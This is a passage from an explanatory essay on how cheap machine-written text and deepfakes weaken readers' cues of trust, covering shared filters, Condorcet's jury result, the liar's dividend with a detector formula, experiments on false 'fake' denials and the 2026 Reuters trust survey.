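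Researchers who judge one another's work face a similar problem. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that trust in a scientific claim rests on the inference "this looks convincing, therefore it is probably true". That inference works only while convincing claims tend to be true. In an early test the paper cites, reviewers who didn't know the source mistook 32% of ChatGPT's invented abstracts for real ones.

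### What this means for unknown writers

Readers choose among articles much as employers choose among applicants. If readers can no longer infer much from good prose, they will rely more on names they know. This is reasonable, but it hurts a hydrologist with a new blog, who could once have won readers by clearly explaining why her town floods.

Readers may lose more than employers did, because an employer who hires a less able worker at least pays a lower wage, while someone who reads a worse article for free saves nothing. The studies of cover letters don't show how large this loss is for writing, because a published article can be direct evidence of the writer's ability in a way that a cover letter can't. For example, if the hydrologist publishes her own measurements of the river, other people can compare them with the official gauge.

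Somebody has to check unknown blogs before anyone can recommend them. Suppose one in twenty is good and each takes two minutes to judge. Finding a good one then takes 40 minutes on average, which isn't worth it for a single reader. If that reader recommends the blog to a thousand others, the search works out to 2.4 seconds for each of them. Editors, librarians and people who compile lists of links do this work, and readers who only follow known names depend on them to find anything new.

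### How one reader's filter affects others

Writers adapt to the filters readers use, especially the popular ones. Suppose it costs €50 to fake a cue, such as a professional design, and each additional visitor brings in one cent. Faking the cue pays only if it attracts more than 5,000 visitors, so writers have little reason to fake one that few readers use. If software cuts the cost to ten cents, faking pays with as few as 11 additional visitors. A reader who tells everyone about a cue that works for her may therefore help make it unreliable. This risk is smaller for cues that stay expensive to fake, such as years of accurate reporting.

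Readers who share a filter also share its mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects a good source one time in five. If ten readers each use a different filter and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the source is about one in ten million. At least one of them will almost certainly read it and can tell the others. If all ten use the same filter, the chance that they all reject it is one in five.

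Independent judgement also helps with deciding what is true. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time, a result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If all eleven rely on the same chatbot, and it is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right only 70% of the time. A shared filter that is right 95% of the time would do better than the independent majority, and it would be easier to correct, since one complaint could fix a mistake for everybody. A shared filter is most dangerous when people mistake it for several independent opinions, as when different websites rely on the same detector.

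Checking a source, by contrast, can help people who never check anything. Suppose a publisher gains *g* for each reader who believes an invented story and loses *l* for each one who exposes it. If a share *c* of readers check, inventing the story pays only if

*c* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

If a publisher loses 99 times as much from being exposed as it gains from fooling a reader, only 1% of readers need to check to keep it honest, and the other 99% benefit without checking. Too few may check, however, because one more check hardly changes *c* and each reader is tempted to leave it to others. The protection also depends on readers making their findings public, since a publisher loses very little when someone quietly closes the page. It fails with anonymous sites, whose owners can start again under another name. If they lose only as much from exposure as they gain from fooling a reader, half of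 all readers would have to check.

### When recordings prove less

People who write about public events have long faced another kind of check, which is that someone might produce a recording. The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that fakes weaken this check even when nobody believes them. A recording carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability, and it changes that probability a lot only if such a recording would be unlikely to exist had the event not happened.

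Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister insulted a voter, and a 50% chance that a recording would surface if she did. If the chance of a convincing fake surfacing if she didn't is one in a thousand, a viewer who sees a recording should be 98% sure that she insulted the voter. If that chance rises to one in twenty, he should be only 53% sure. The recording is then much weaker evidence, even if it is genuine and he has never come across a fake.

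In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support what people tell one another about public events in two ways. They settle disputes, as when a tape shows that a witness remembered wrongly. They also discourage lying, because anyone describing a public meeting knows that a recording might turn up. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop. If it weakens, readers of written reports lose some protection, even though those reports contain no video.

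Fallis argues that how much a viewer can learn from a recording depends on how common fakes really are. People may overestimate how common they are and doubt recordings that deserve belief, much as warnings about misinformation can lower belief in true claims.

Anyone caught on a genuine recording can exploit the doubt. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as the probability that a viewer should give to a recording being fake after it has passed a check. If a share *k* of recordings is fake, and a detector catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine ones, this probability is

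*k*(1 − *s*) / [*k*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*)(1 − *f*)].

If a fifth of recordings are fake and a politician denies a genuine one, an unaided viewer would put the chance that the denial is true at 20%. That chance drops to under 3% if the recording passes a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. Signing genuine recordings at the source removes the benefit of denying them, but it increases the benefit of denying unsigned ones, because viewers have reason to suspect a recording without a signature once most honest people sign.

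### Does crying "fake" work?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), through five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

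When people had only read about the scandal, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with saying nothing, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable. When people had watched a video, the replies helped in only one of four tests. The wording may partly explain the difference, since politicians accused of something on video had to claim that the video was a deepfake, while the others could simply deny the story.

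In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find an effect with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

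This is a large difference, but an apology for being drunk confirms that the politician was drunk. The experiment had no group that saw no reply, so it can't show whether the lie helped or the apology hurt. The researchers' own analysis suggests the apology was partly responsible, because people's belief that someone had manipulated the clip explained only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points). Still, participants rated the genuine clips as more likely to be fake after the politician said they were. Most of them would not have seen the clips before, whereas people in the American experiments were often somewhat familiar with theirs.

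Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that one false denial lowered general trust in the media. These findings are reassuring about a single false denial, but they are little evidence about the effect of hundreds over several years.

### What surveys of trust can show

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 is an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, 37% of respondents trust the news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

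The timing of the fall in trust doesn't fit well with machine-written text as the cause. Trust was 40% in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the survey. By Graphite's count, the machine-written share of new articles rose fastest in the first year after ChatGPT's release and had levelled off well before trust fell. The effect could have come late, and people may have reacted more to fake pictures and videos than to text. There are also other possible causes. Social media and video networks have overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most common way of getting news, and weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Politicians attack journalists in many of these countries. A survey of different people each year can't separate these causes, and its average hides the 19 markets where trust didn't fall.

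Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says that people mostly still trust the news providers they know best. This fits what happened with the Süddeutsche Zeitung's subscribers, who became a little more doubtful but kept subscribing. But the best-known provider isn't always the most reliable, so the survey can't show whether people have moved towards reliable providers or only towards familiar ones.

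It also can't show whether the lost trust was deserved. If news has become less accurate, people are right to trust it less. If it hasn't, those who trust it less will now miss more of what is true. To find out, researchers would have to check the accuracy of the same outlets every year and see whether trust fell most where accuracy did.
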